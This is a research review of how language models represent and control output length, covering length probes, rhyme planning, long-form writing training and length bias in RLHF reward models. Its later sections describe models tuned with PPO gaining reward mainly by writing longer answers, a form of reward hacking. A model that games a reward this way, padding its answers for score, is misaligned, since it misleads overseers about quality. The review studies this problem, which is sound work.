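Some of the probe's error is unavoidable, because a model that samples its tokens gives answers of different lengths to the same prompt. When the researchers drew ten answers to each GSM8K question, the length of an answer differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens on average. The probe's error was 42 tokens, which is not far above that.

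The wording of the prompt explains part of the probe's success. A predictor given only the prompt's length and vocabulary, and none of the model's activations, had an error of 50.5 tokens on GSM8K, achieving about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. Long word problems tend to need long solutions, so prompt length helps predict answer length even if the model has no plan. The other half of the improvement probably reflects something the network has computed about the question, such as how many steps the solution needs.

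Another probe read the activations at every token and estimated how much of the answer was left. It beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of them, it also beat a simple countdown from the first estimate by more than one token, so the activations usually gain new information about length as the model writes. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat the constant guess on other datasets in 29 of 44 cases, while probes trained on counting did so in only 2 of 28. The failures suggest that the probes rely partly on cues specific to one kind of task.

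The estimate changed most at the word "Wait", which models often use to begin a correction. This was measured in the smaller Qwen3-4B because Llama 3.1 never wrote the word in its GSM8K answers. Qwen wrote it 55 times in 1,287 answers, and the estimate of remaining length jumped by 73 tokens on average. At similar positions elsewhere, it fell by 0.7. The network may represent that more work lies ahead, or the probe may simply have learned to raise its estimate at "Wait" because long stretches of text tend to follow it. The estimates were also poor in these answers. In one, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

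To test whether the probe's direction affects length, the researchers added it to Llama's activations at layer 24 while the model answered GSM8K questions. The mean length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the sign and strength of the steering, compared with 227 without it. They chose the layer and the range of strengths after trying three layers, and the other two gave erratic results. At layer 16, two thirds of the answers reached the length limit with steering half as strong. They did not check whether the steered answers were still correct, or whether a random vector would also have changed the length. The experiment shows that steering along this direction can change length in one model on one dataset, but not whether the model uses the estimate when it isn't steered.

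All these results come from answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. On OpenThoughts-1k, this limit excluded about a third of Llama's answers, so the study provides little evidence about long outputs.

Activations also record how much the model has already written. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, recovered this length almost perfectly from an early layer of Llama 2 7B. They also made a Llama 2 model's summaries longer or shorter by scaling a few length-related units. A model can stop at the right point just by recognising that the answer is complete. It therefore doesn't need signals about the eventual length, although Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* that any model able to decide when to pick the end token must have them in its activations. For example, if an answer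 has a 50% chance of ending at each paragraph break, the average length is predictable, but no early signal could show whether a particular answer will have one paragraph or four.

### Story characters and final answers

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested whether a model's prompt activations encode the content of its answer as well as the length. They trained small non-linear probes on the activations of four chat models and the matching base models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before the models had written anything, the probes could predict, better than chance, how many steps a mathematical solution would take, which option a model would choose after explaining its reasons, and whether that choice would be right. Length was easier to predict in the chat models than in the base models, which fits the idea that models learn from fine-tuning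 how long an answer should be. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were much less accurate than the probes.

In one task, the model read the opening sentence of a story and added a sentence introducing a new animal. The probe predicted which of the model's four most common animals would appear, with accuracy clearly above chance. Its accuracy fell in the middle of the text and rose again shortly before the animal appeared. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an early plan, followed by more local writing and then a return to the plan.

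They did not test whether changing the activations would change the animal, but Hanna and Ameisen did. They patched the last token of the prompt, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice was stored there, the other animal should have appeared, but it did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model. Most of the time the animal stayed the same. One possible reason is that a probe can detect which animals the opening sentence favours, such as a duck if it mentions a pond, before the model has chosen one. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal, as in "a small, curious fox", would suit many others, so the task requires little planning. Their test could still have missed a plan spread over several tokens.

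### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the second line has to lead up to its last word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The model was therefore planning the last word in advance and working backward from it to write the line.

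Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds details of the original study. For the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break before the second line. Inserting a word succeeded in 70% of a random sample of 25 poems. However, the team found representations of planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tools missed some or the model does not always plan.

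Much smaller models seem to write rhyming lines without planning the rhyme first. Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he inserted a word at the line break, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, without changing the rhyme. He also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

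*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. The paper also used a stricter test of whether a model uses this information, which was to patch in activations from a couplet with another rhyme and see whether the output shifted towards that rhyme. The output shifted only in Gemma 3 27B.

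Size is not the only factor in whether a model plans ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) identifies a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and is also active at the line break, where the model could be planning its next rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active there, and steering at the line break doesn't change Llama's rhyme. Steering can make planning look more common than it is, because researchers can push the activations much harder than the model would by itself.

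Hanna and Ameisen found how a model can rhyme with little planning. In the larger Qwen3 models, features that mark the approach of a line's end become active late in the second line. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the network copies the required sound from there. When the researchers steered that sound at the end of the first line, Qwen3-14B produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so some forward planning occurs. But the steered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. In a small minority of couplets, the model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night", by representing "night" a few words early.

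### Short foresight in reasoning

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, applied probes to written reasoning on 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. With one digit still to count, the probe's prediction of the final answer was no better than chance. After the last digit, it was right 97% of the time for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B.

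This is good evidence that the model hasn't worked out the answer in advance, but weaker evidence that it has no plan. Someone counting coins, for example, knows how to proceed and when to stop, but doesn't know the total until the last coin.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether probes could predict the next eight tokens. In the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, except on tasks like Parity, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Probes usually couldn't reliably estimate the reasoning's total length from its first few tokens. They did better on Parity, but there the length of the reasoning depends on the length of the list, which the network can get directly from the prompt.

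On questions about general knowledge and common sense, the probes could often predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning. These predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues regard them as a rough impression. When they skipped the reasoning wherever the early prediction had high confidence, they avoided it on 16% of the common-sense questions, and Qwen3-32B's average accuracy across all tasks hardly changed.

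These findings conflict less with the remaining-length probe than they appear to. A model could encode roughly how long its answer will be without having planned each sentence. *How Much is Left?* also tests only whether a probe beats a constant guess, while Xu and colleagues look for a reliable forecast. A correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 would pass the first test and could fail the second. The remaining-length study also used shorter texts, excluding anything over 1,024 tokens, whereas Qwen3-32B's reasoning averaged more than 7,000.

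None of these experiments found a detailed plan for a page of text, though none tested the leading models of 2026. A rough representation of length and subject may be enough to keep an ordinary answer on topic, especially since the network can draw on the request at every step, much as Qwen3 draws on earlier text for its rhyme. Such a rough representation would do much less to prevent a contradiction between two chapters of a story.

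### Why next-token training would reward foresight

People often know roughly where a sentence is going, so their next word can depend on words they haven't written yet. A model that anticipates those later words will predict the next one better. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models do this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next.

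Suppose a model that ignores the upcoming noun gives "a" a probability of 80% and "an" 20%, while a model that anticipates the noun gives the correct article 90%. When "an" is correct, anticipating the noun cuts the log loss on that token from 1.61 to 0.11. When "a" is correct, the loss falls only from 0.22 to 0.11, so anticipating the noun reduces the loss mainly when the less common article is correct. The Qwen3 results fit this pattern. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time. Removing the features for the planned noun hurt performance on "an" but had almost no effect on "a".

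Training can also reward a network for computing information that is useful only later. If the prediction of the 50th token draws on activations at the 10th, the loss at the 50th changes how the network computes those activations. So the activations at the last token of a prompt can come to hold information that the network uses many tokens later.

It is less obvious why training would reward an estimate of length. Early in a 300-token answer, the end token is very unlikely to come next whether 200 or 280 tokens remain, so knowing the exact number would barely reduce the loss. The estimate may be a by-product of information that does help, such as the question's difficulty and the kind of answer it calls for.

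Planning is also hard to learn. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that networks learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss, partly because articles and rhymes each need a separate mechanism. Teacher forcing further weakens the pressure to plan, as it does in the path-finding task. If a model fails to foresee "accountant" and favours "a", training supplies "an" as the next input anyway. Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning to put more pressure on models to plan, because the model has to continue from its own "a", but they did not test this.

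## What sets how long a model can write

In 2024, leading chat models could read more than 100,000 tokens at once but rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words, even when a user asked for 10,000. If next-token training caused this limit, more training with the same loss should not remove it. If the models had instead learned to stop early from the example answers they were trained on, training them on longer examples should help.

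### The 2,000-word ceiling

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with requests such as "Write a 10000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire", varying the requested length from 1,000 to 30,000 words. Every model's output levelled off at around 2,000 words. Average output length fell when requests exceeded 10,000 words, because the models refused more often. No output reached the service's token limit, and almost none contained repetition that could have inflated its length.

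To find the cause, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4-9B, a base model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, three times on a set of 180,000 example conversations. Each time, they left out answers above a different length limit.

| Longest answer kept (words) | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72% | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 98% | about 900 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | about 1,800 |

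All three runs used the same loss and generation method, so neither can explain the difference. The last step, putting back about 3,400 answers of 1,000 to 2,000 words, doubled the longest output even though those answers were less than 2% of the data. The base model had also seen much longer texts in pretraining, so the shorter outputs were not simply due to a lack of exposure to long text.

The end token explains how so few examples can matter so much. Of the 180,000 answers, about 3,600 run past 1,000 words and only about 180 run past 2,000. If a model matches these frequencies, 95% of its answers that reach 1,000 words will end before 2,000. If an answer can end only at a paragraph break, and there is one every 100 words, the chance of stopping at each break is 26%. At that rate, an answer that has reached 1,000 words has about one chance in 500 billion of reaching 10,000. A request for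 10,000 words ought to make stopping less likely, but the training data contains almost no examples from which the model could learn by how much.

### Training on longer examples

Few people write 10,000-word answers for a training set, and existing models could not write them in one go. Bai and colleagues produced long answers with a program called AgentWrite. It first prompts GPT-4o for an outline with a main point and a word count for each paragraph. GPT-4o then writes the paragraphs in order, with the text so far included in each prompt. This raised GPT-4o's longest output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. The judge's scores for coherence and clarity fell by only about 2%, though some texts repeated earlier points. When GPT-4o wrote all the paragraphs in parallel, without the other paragraphs in the prompt, coherence fell by 6%.

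The researchers used AgentWrite to answer 6,000 requests and added the results to the 180,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on the mixture could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single response. The table shows how different additions affected GLM-4-9B. A length score of 100 means outputs matched the requested length, and an output shorter than a third of the requested length scores 0.

| Added to the ordinary examples | Length score, requests for 2,000–4,000 words | Length score, requests for 4,000–20,000 words | Quality, requests for 4,000–20,000 words |
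|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7 | 0 | 71.9 |
| 6,000 AgentWrite answers | 76.0 | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| The same answers, each preceded by its outline | 78.2 | 81.4 | 75.0 |
| 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, with invented requests | 18.1 | 0 | 69.9 |

GPT-4o both wrote the added answers and judged quality, so its quality scores may have favoured the models trained on those answers. The length scores don't have this problem.

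The last row is hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory. The training texts in that row were 2,000 to 32,000 words long, so the training set was not capped at 2,000 words, yet the model still stopped early. Bai and colleagues blame messy web pages and requests that did not resemble those of real users. If they are right, long examples help only when a model can learn from them which requests call for a long answer.

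Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs*, found more evidence for this in the AgentWrite data. About 71% of the requests did not state a length, and many of the rest had answers far from the length requested. One user asked for 50,000 words and got 16,199. After removing both kinds of example, they had only 666 left.

These 666 examples worked better than the full set of 6,000. Qwen2-7B, a small chat model from Alibaba, had a length score of 48.9 before this training. It scored 52.8 after training on all 6,000 examples mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and 70.4 after training on the 666 alone. With GLM-4, Chen and colleagues nearly matched LongWriter's scores using less than 4% as many training instances. They needed fewer partly because they started with a finished chat model, which had already learned to answer questions. Even so,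 if a few hundred examples can change how long a model writes, the model probably had most of the ability already.

### Reinforcement learning without long examples

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B without any example answers. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same request and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Each answer received three rewards.

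The first was for length. Another model estimated a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. For an answer of n words, a range from L_low to L_high and a maximum of L_max, the reward was

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}n/L_{\text{low}} & n<L_{\text{low}}\\ 1 & L_{\text{low}}\le n\le L_{\text{high}}\\ (L_{\max}-n)/(L_{\max}-L_{\text{high}}) & n>L_{\text{high}}\end{cases}$$

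A 900-word answer to that essay request earns a reward of 0.33, and an 1,800-word answer earns 0.67. If the reward were all or nothing, a model that always stopped at 1,000 words would never earn any reward and would have nothing to learn from.

The second reward came from a reward model trained on human preferences about writing. The third checked the format and penalised repetition, since a model could otherwise reach the required length by repeating nearly the same paragraph. The researchers put the three rewards on a common scale within each group and gave them equal weight, so length could not outweigh quality.

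They also compared this method with SFT on LongWriter's examples, using ratings based on pairwise comparisons of answers to 100 writing requests:

| Training | From Qwen2.5-32B | After extra pretraining on books, reports and papers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on long examples | 964 | 971 |
| Reinforcement learning, answering directly | 668 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering | 1,221 | 1,447 |

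Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning beats SFT, but in their experiments it did so only when the model reasoned before writing. Without reasoning, it did much worse. Training LongWriter to imitate outlines had made little difference, so the gain from reasoning may come from rewarding a model for plans that lead to good texts. Wu and colleagues built their writing reward model from Qwen2.5-72B, which also served as the judge, so the two could have similar biases. However, human annotators preferred the final model on balance to two much larger ones.

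The safeguards against padding worked only partly. Wu and colleagues report that the model sometimes repeated passages with small changes that the repetition check missed, opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", and used fancy words for effect. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) later tested the model on story requests and found that it ran far over length and repeated itself heavily. It came last of 15 in their pairwise comparisons on those requests.

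Their own experiment also complicates the idea that the length of training examples caps the length of output. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small chat model, on about 1,400 human-written stories, none longer than 4,000 words. SFT on these stories made the model write far more than requested, and quality collapsed. With GRPO, which used rewards from an AI judge and added a human story to each group for comparison, the model wrote 72% of the requested length when asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words. The original model wrote 88%, but its quality score at that length was −11.8, compared with 44.1 after GRPO. The 4,000-word maximum in the new data therefore didn't cap the output. The result is not conclusive, though, because Qwen3.5 had already been through post-training that may have included longer answers.

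### Writing to a requested length

Writing 10,000 words is a different skill from matching a requested word count. Words vary in how many tokens they take, so a 100-word limit does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) describes using a separate program to count the text so far and insert the count at the end of each sentence. Fine-tuning on texts that contain such counts helps the model use them.

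Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, tried to teach the counting to the model itself. They used 8,732 requests with lengths between 10 and 4,000 words. For a request of c words and an answer of L words, the reward was

$$R=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{|L-c|}{c}\right)$$

so an answer 20% too long or too short earned 0.8. They combined this with a second task. After the model had written an answer, they showed it the text, asked how many words it contained and trained it on the correct number. An answer of the wrong length was still a perfectly good counting exercise.

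The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. In the first two columns of scores, higher is better.

| Training | Length score, all targets | Length score, long targets | Average error, short targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 53.8 | 78.9 | 24.0 |
| SFT | 30.1 | 82.0 | 47.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.9 | 93.8 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with counting | 80.6 | 96.8 | 7.0 |

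Supervised fine-tuning helped slightly with long targets but doubled the error on short ones. Counting practice alone barely changed the overall scores of two small models, which went from 46.0 to 46.8 and from 40.9 to 40.7. But models that practised counting before reinforcement learning then gained about four points more on average than those that had only reinforcement learning. A model may be able to tell how long a text is without using that information to decide when to stop, which Zhang and colleagues call a "cognition-action gap".

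They also used probes to look for information about length inside the network. From about the second layer onwards, a probe at the last token of an answer could read the number of words written. A probe at the first token, before the answer existed, could predict its eventual length only from about the tenth layer. They interpret the first signal as counting and the second as planning. The final LARFT model had the strongest signals of both kinds.

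The planning result has a simpler explanation if the test requests included a length, as the training requests did. The probe could then be reading the requested number, which the network has copied from the prompt. That number would predict the length of LARFT's answers better than the length of other models' answers because LARFT follows it more closely. This objection applies less to the remaining-length probe discussed earlier, since most questions in its datasets did not specify a length.

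### Shortfalls and variation between runs

A model that writes 10,000 words once may not do so again. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation by running each model five times on every task in a benchmark called VOLTBench. The tasks include stories, diaries, company profiles and libraries of Python functions, in English and Chinese. Each requires a fixed number of sections, from 5 to 500, and the longest require about 100,000 words.

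The results below are for a text of 100 sections and about 20,000 words. The last column is the standard deviation of the length divided by its mean.

| Model | Average length (words) | Average number of sections | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 2 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 10 | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 7 | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,198 | 4 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 21 | 2% |
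| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45 | 45% |

Consistent length isn't a strength if a model fails the same way every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied the least because it always stopped after two sections. LongWriter wrote the most but varied the most, and both 3,500 and 9,000 words would have been within its normal range. It was also repetitive, and the judge gave its stories the lowest score.

When models failed, they usually either stopped early, often with a closing remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful", or jumped from an early section to the last one. In two Qwen models, attention to the instructions normally peaked at the start of each new section, but this pattern broke down before the text went wrong. He et al. report this only as a correlation.

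They then changed how Qwen2.5-7B generated text, without training it further. Their program gave the end token a probability of zero until the last section and blocked common closing remarks. Once a section was long enough, the program also made the next section's title much more likely. The average length rose from 445 words to 15,651, and variation between runs was 14%. The judge's quality score was 86.7%, the same as for the original short texts.

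This is strong evidence that the model had been stopping long before it ran out of things to write. It is weaker evidence that the model can stay coherent over a long text, because a hundred short sections depend on each other less than the parts of one continuous argument do. The program also supplied the structure, so the model didn't have to keep track of which section came next.

### Output caps and what current models write

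The models in that table date mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones write much more. In their study of contradictions in long stories, Li and colleagues asked models for 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-4o wrote 1,241 on average, Grok 4 wrote 2,765, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5,091 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 8,929. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026), essays that OpenAI's models wrote in instalments averaged 36,000 characters (roughly 6,000 words) for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 313,000 characters (roughly 52,000 words) for GPT-5.

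Providers also cap the length of each response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page for a model released in September 2026, lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 English words. The cap is a poor guide to how much a model will write, since the models that stopped at 2,000 words in 2024 were well below their caps.

Rajendhran and colleagues compared several 2026 models with human authors on story requests. The table shows how much each wrote as a share of the requested length, along with a quality score from an AI judge.

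| Writer | Share of length, 1,000–4,000 words requested | Share of length, 8,000–12,000 words requested | Quality, shorter requests | Quality, longer requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 139% | 94% | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111% | 109% | 66.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119% | 57% | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 36% | 53.9 | 47.1 |
| Human authors | 100% | 100% | 68.1 | 71.4 |

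GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the longer targets, but their quality scores fell by 17 and 14 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its quality but wrote little more than half the requested length. The human stories scored slightly higher when they were longer, so the lower scores were not just a penalty for length. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, which makes the fall in its own scores harder to dismiss as bias.

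Models differ widely in how well they keep to a word limit. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked models to read about a dozen documents on a fictional military crisis and write a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never went over in 50 briefs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 and went over in 27 of 30, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5,239 and went over every time.

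Astra's briefs on ten crises all had between 2,146 and 2,504 words, a far narrower range than GPT-4o mini or LongWriter showed in repeated runs of a single VOLTBench task. Astra also stayed under the limit at its lowest reasoning setting, where it used about 24 reasoning tokens, so it didn't need to write out a plan first.

Without the 3,000-word limit, Astra averaged 7,084 words, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote fewer than 1,800. Gemini had written 2,090 words with the limit, which seems to have served partly as a suggested length. Because both models had the same task, the fourfold difference in length must come from the models themselves.

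### How much the loss matters

The cut-off experiment and the blocked end token both suggest that short outputs come mainly from learned stopping habits. How the loss is averaged affects how well a model learns when to stop. Suppose a training batch contains one answer of 200 tokens and another of 10,000. If the program averages the loss within each answer and then across answers, each token of the long answer counts for a fiftieth as much as a token of the short one. Bai and colleagues found that this made their models worse at long outputs, so they averaged over all the tokens in the batch instead. But long answers then supply most of the loss, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is one reason SFT made their models worse at short targets.

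Even with sensible weighting, stopping in the right place has little effect on the log loss. If the average token in a 1,000-token answer adds 0.5 to the loss, the whole answer adds about 500. Giving the end token only a 10% chance where the writer stopped adds another 2.3, less than half a percent of the total. Under LARFT's reward, by contrast, an answer twice the requested length gets zero. This may be why reinforcement learning was so much better at hitting exact lengths, whereas a few hundred well-matched examples were enough to get models to write at length.

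Outsiders can't separate these influences in the leading commercial models because the developers don't publish the example answers or the rewards. The growth from GPT-4o's 1,241 words to GPT-5's 9,050 could reflect longer examples, rewards for following instructions, or both.

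## The case that preference training teaches verbosity

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model by example how long its answers should be, and preference tuning then usually makes them longer. Researchers had reported this growth since 2020 but, as Singhal and colleagues note, largely dismissed it as a side effect of PPO, then the standard algorithm for RLHF. Singhal and colleagues traced it to the reward model instead. In their account, the longer answer in a comparison is preferred slightly more often. A reward model trained on such comparisons learns to rely heavily on length, and the chat model then learns that adding text is an easy way to raise its score. If they are right, much of the extra length is an artefact of training that exaggerates a slight preference for longer answers.

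### A slight preference for longer answers

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. The preferences in Stack come from votes on technical answers on the Stack Exchange websites. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, using prompts designed to make one of them less helpful. Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Longer answers had the smallest advantage in WebGPT, the only set built from direct human comparisons.

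A larger study of human ratings also found that people tended to rate longer answers higher. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023 to answers from 21 models. Each person saw up to four answers to the same prompt and rated them from 1 to 100. Of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, but the study did not check whether they were. Half the answers had 57 words or fewer, so the result is little evidence of whether people would prefer 1,000 words to 500.

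In some data, preferred answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a 2026 study of reward modelling, found that they averaged 956 and 940 characters respectively, a difference of less than 2%. A preference for longer answers also isn't necessarily a bias. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) points out that people who ask for a detailed text may prefer the longer one because it contains more useful information. The concern is greater when the longer answers aren't better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the losing ones, while preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter for safety.

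### From slight preference to strong shortcut

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much a reward model should favour length if it only reproduced the imbalance in its training data. Suppose the longer answer wins a share q of the comparisons and the model learns nothing else about the answers. Its loss is lowest when it gives the longer answer a lead of

$$\Delta r=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For WebGPT, this lead is 0.23 points. A good reward model would also learn other things, and these should outweigh such a small lead on most pairs.

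Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. To see what the reward models had learned, they generated eight answers to each prompt and measured how closely score correlated with length.

| Preferences | Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
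| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in scores among answers to the same question. The accuracy figures are similar. Guessing is right 50% of the time, and a rule that ignores the content improves on that by 44% to 50% as much as the reward model does, depending on the dataset.

These correlations alone don't prove that the reward model exaggerated the labellers' preference. Individual choices are noisy, and a reward model averages out much of that noise. If labellers shared only a slight preference about length and agreed on nothing else, a perfectly accurate reward model's scores would still have a correlation of 1 with length. Length could therefore dominate the scores because the labellers cared about it a great deal, or because the model failed to learn the other things they cared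 about.

Singhal and colleagues' study of the training process supports the second explanation. They trained each reward model for five passes through the data. For every pair, they recorded the model's confidence, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and averaged it over the last four passes. Most averages were close to zero, so the model had learned little from most pairs. In most of the pairs with high positive confidence, the preferred answer was longer. When the model strongly favoured the rejected answer, that answer was the longer one in the overwhelming majority of cases.

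A mild imbalance in the training data could become a strong bias towards length. Of every 1,000 WebGPT pairs, 557 train the model to reward length and 443 train it to do the opposite, so the net effect is small but steady. Accuracy may matter more to the labellers, but the network must learn to recognise it before it can reward it, and about 18,000 noisy comparisons may provide too weak a signal for that. Length is easy to detect from the start. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy examples, in which length gives the right answer, may have a disproportionate effect on training. They also trained reward models with 13 billion parameters, which were only slightly more accurate.

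*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) attributes the same pattern to a loss of information. People judge an answer by many qualities, including accuracy, relevance and concision, but the reward model has to compress them into one number. The paper argues that simple features such as length survive this compression better than subtle ones. It also cites evidence that reward models that grade each step of reasoning gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

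A second early study found a weaker link. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores and lengths of 4,000 answers. The correlation coefficients for three reward models were 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18, so length accounted for between 3% and 15% of the variation in scores, though the paper describes the correlation as strong. The study used a different set of human preferences, which covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness. That may have weakened the link, since the safest answer to a dangerous request is often a short refusal.

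### What tuning does with the shortcut

Singhal and colleagues then used PPO to tune 7-billion-parameter chat models against their reward models. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack figure understates the effect because the researchers cut answers off at about 256 tokens, and nearly all of the tuned model's answers must have reached that limit.

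Before PPO, the model answered a WebGPT question about why adults don't roll out of bed with one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards, it wrote seven sentences covering safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Another question asks which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The original model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups, without explanation. The tuned model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and also discussed the other three options. PPO therefore added both padding and improvements, which can't be told apart by average length.

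Even a reward model that merely reproduced the labellers' mild preference could cause a large change in length. The chat model that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If a longer answer leads a shorter one by 0.23 points, tuning multiplies its odds by e^(0.23/β). With β at 1, the factor is 1.26, and a model that had been equally likely to give either answer now gives the longer one 55.7% of the time, exactly as often as the labellers preferred it. With β at 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, the factor is about 300.

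Developers use small values of β because they want the model to give the best answer nearly every time rather than reproduce the labellers' disagreements. But a small β also turns a 56% preference into near certainty. In practice, PPO stops far short of this optimum. Singhal and colleagues ran it for 150 to 200 steps, and their models did not always choose the longest possible answer. The calculation still shows that amplification doesn't require a badly trained reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that found that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight length imbalance in the preference data.

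To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide. Within each group, they compared the average reward before and after PPO, then averaged the differences:

$$\text{gain at equal length}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

n_b is the number of answers in group b, from both models together, and N is the total. Suppose short answers score 0 and long answers score 1 both before and after tuning, but the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the gain at equal length is zero because tuning only changed how often the model gives long answers.

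| Preferences | Total gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share remaining | Share remaining with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement came from writing longer answers. The 2% figure is uncertain, though, because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both models. The last column is more reliable because it comes from runs with three times the penalty, which kept the two models' answers closer in length. Its figure for WebGPT is still only 15%. Stack's high share reflects the length limit rather than better writing. Its answers were already near the cut-off before PPO, so the model had little room to gain reward from length.

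These shares describe the reward model's scores, not the quality of the answers. If the longer answers deserved their higher scores, the same numbers would show a model learning to be more thorough.

### A reward for length alone

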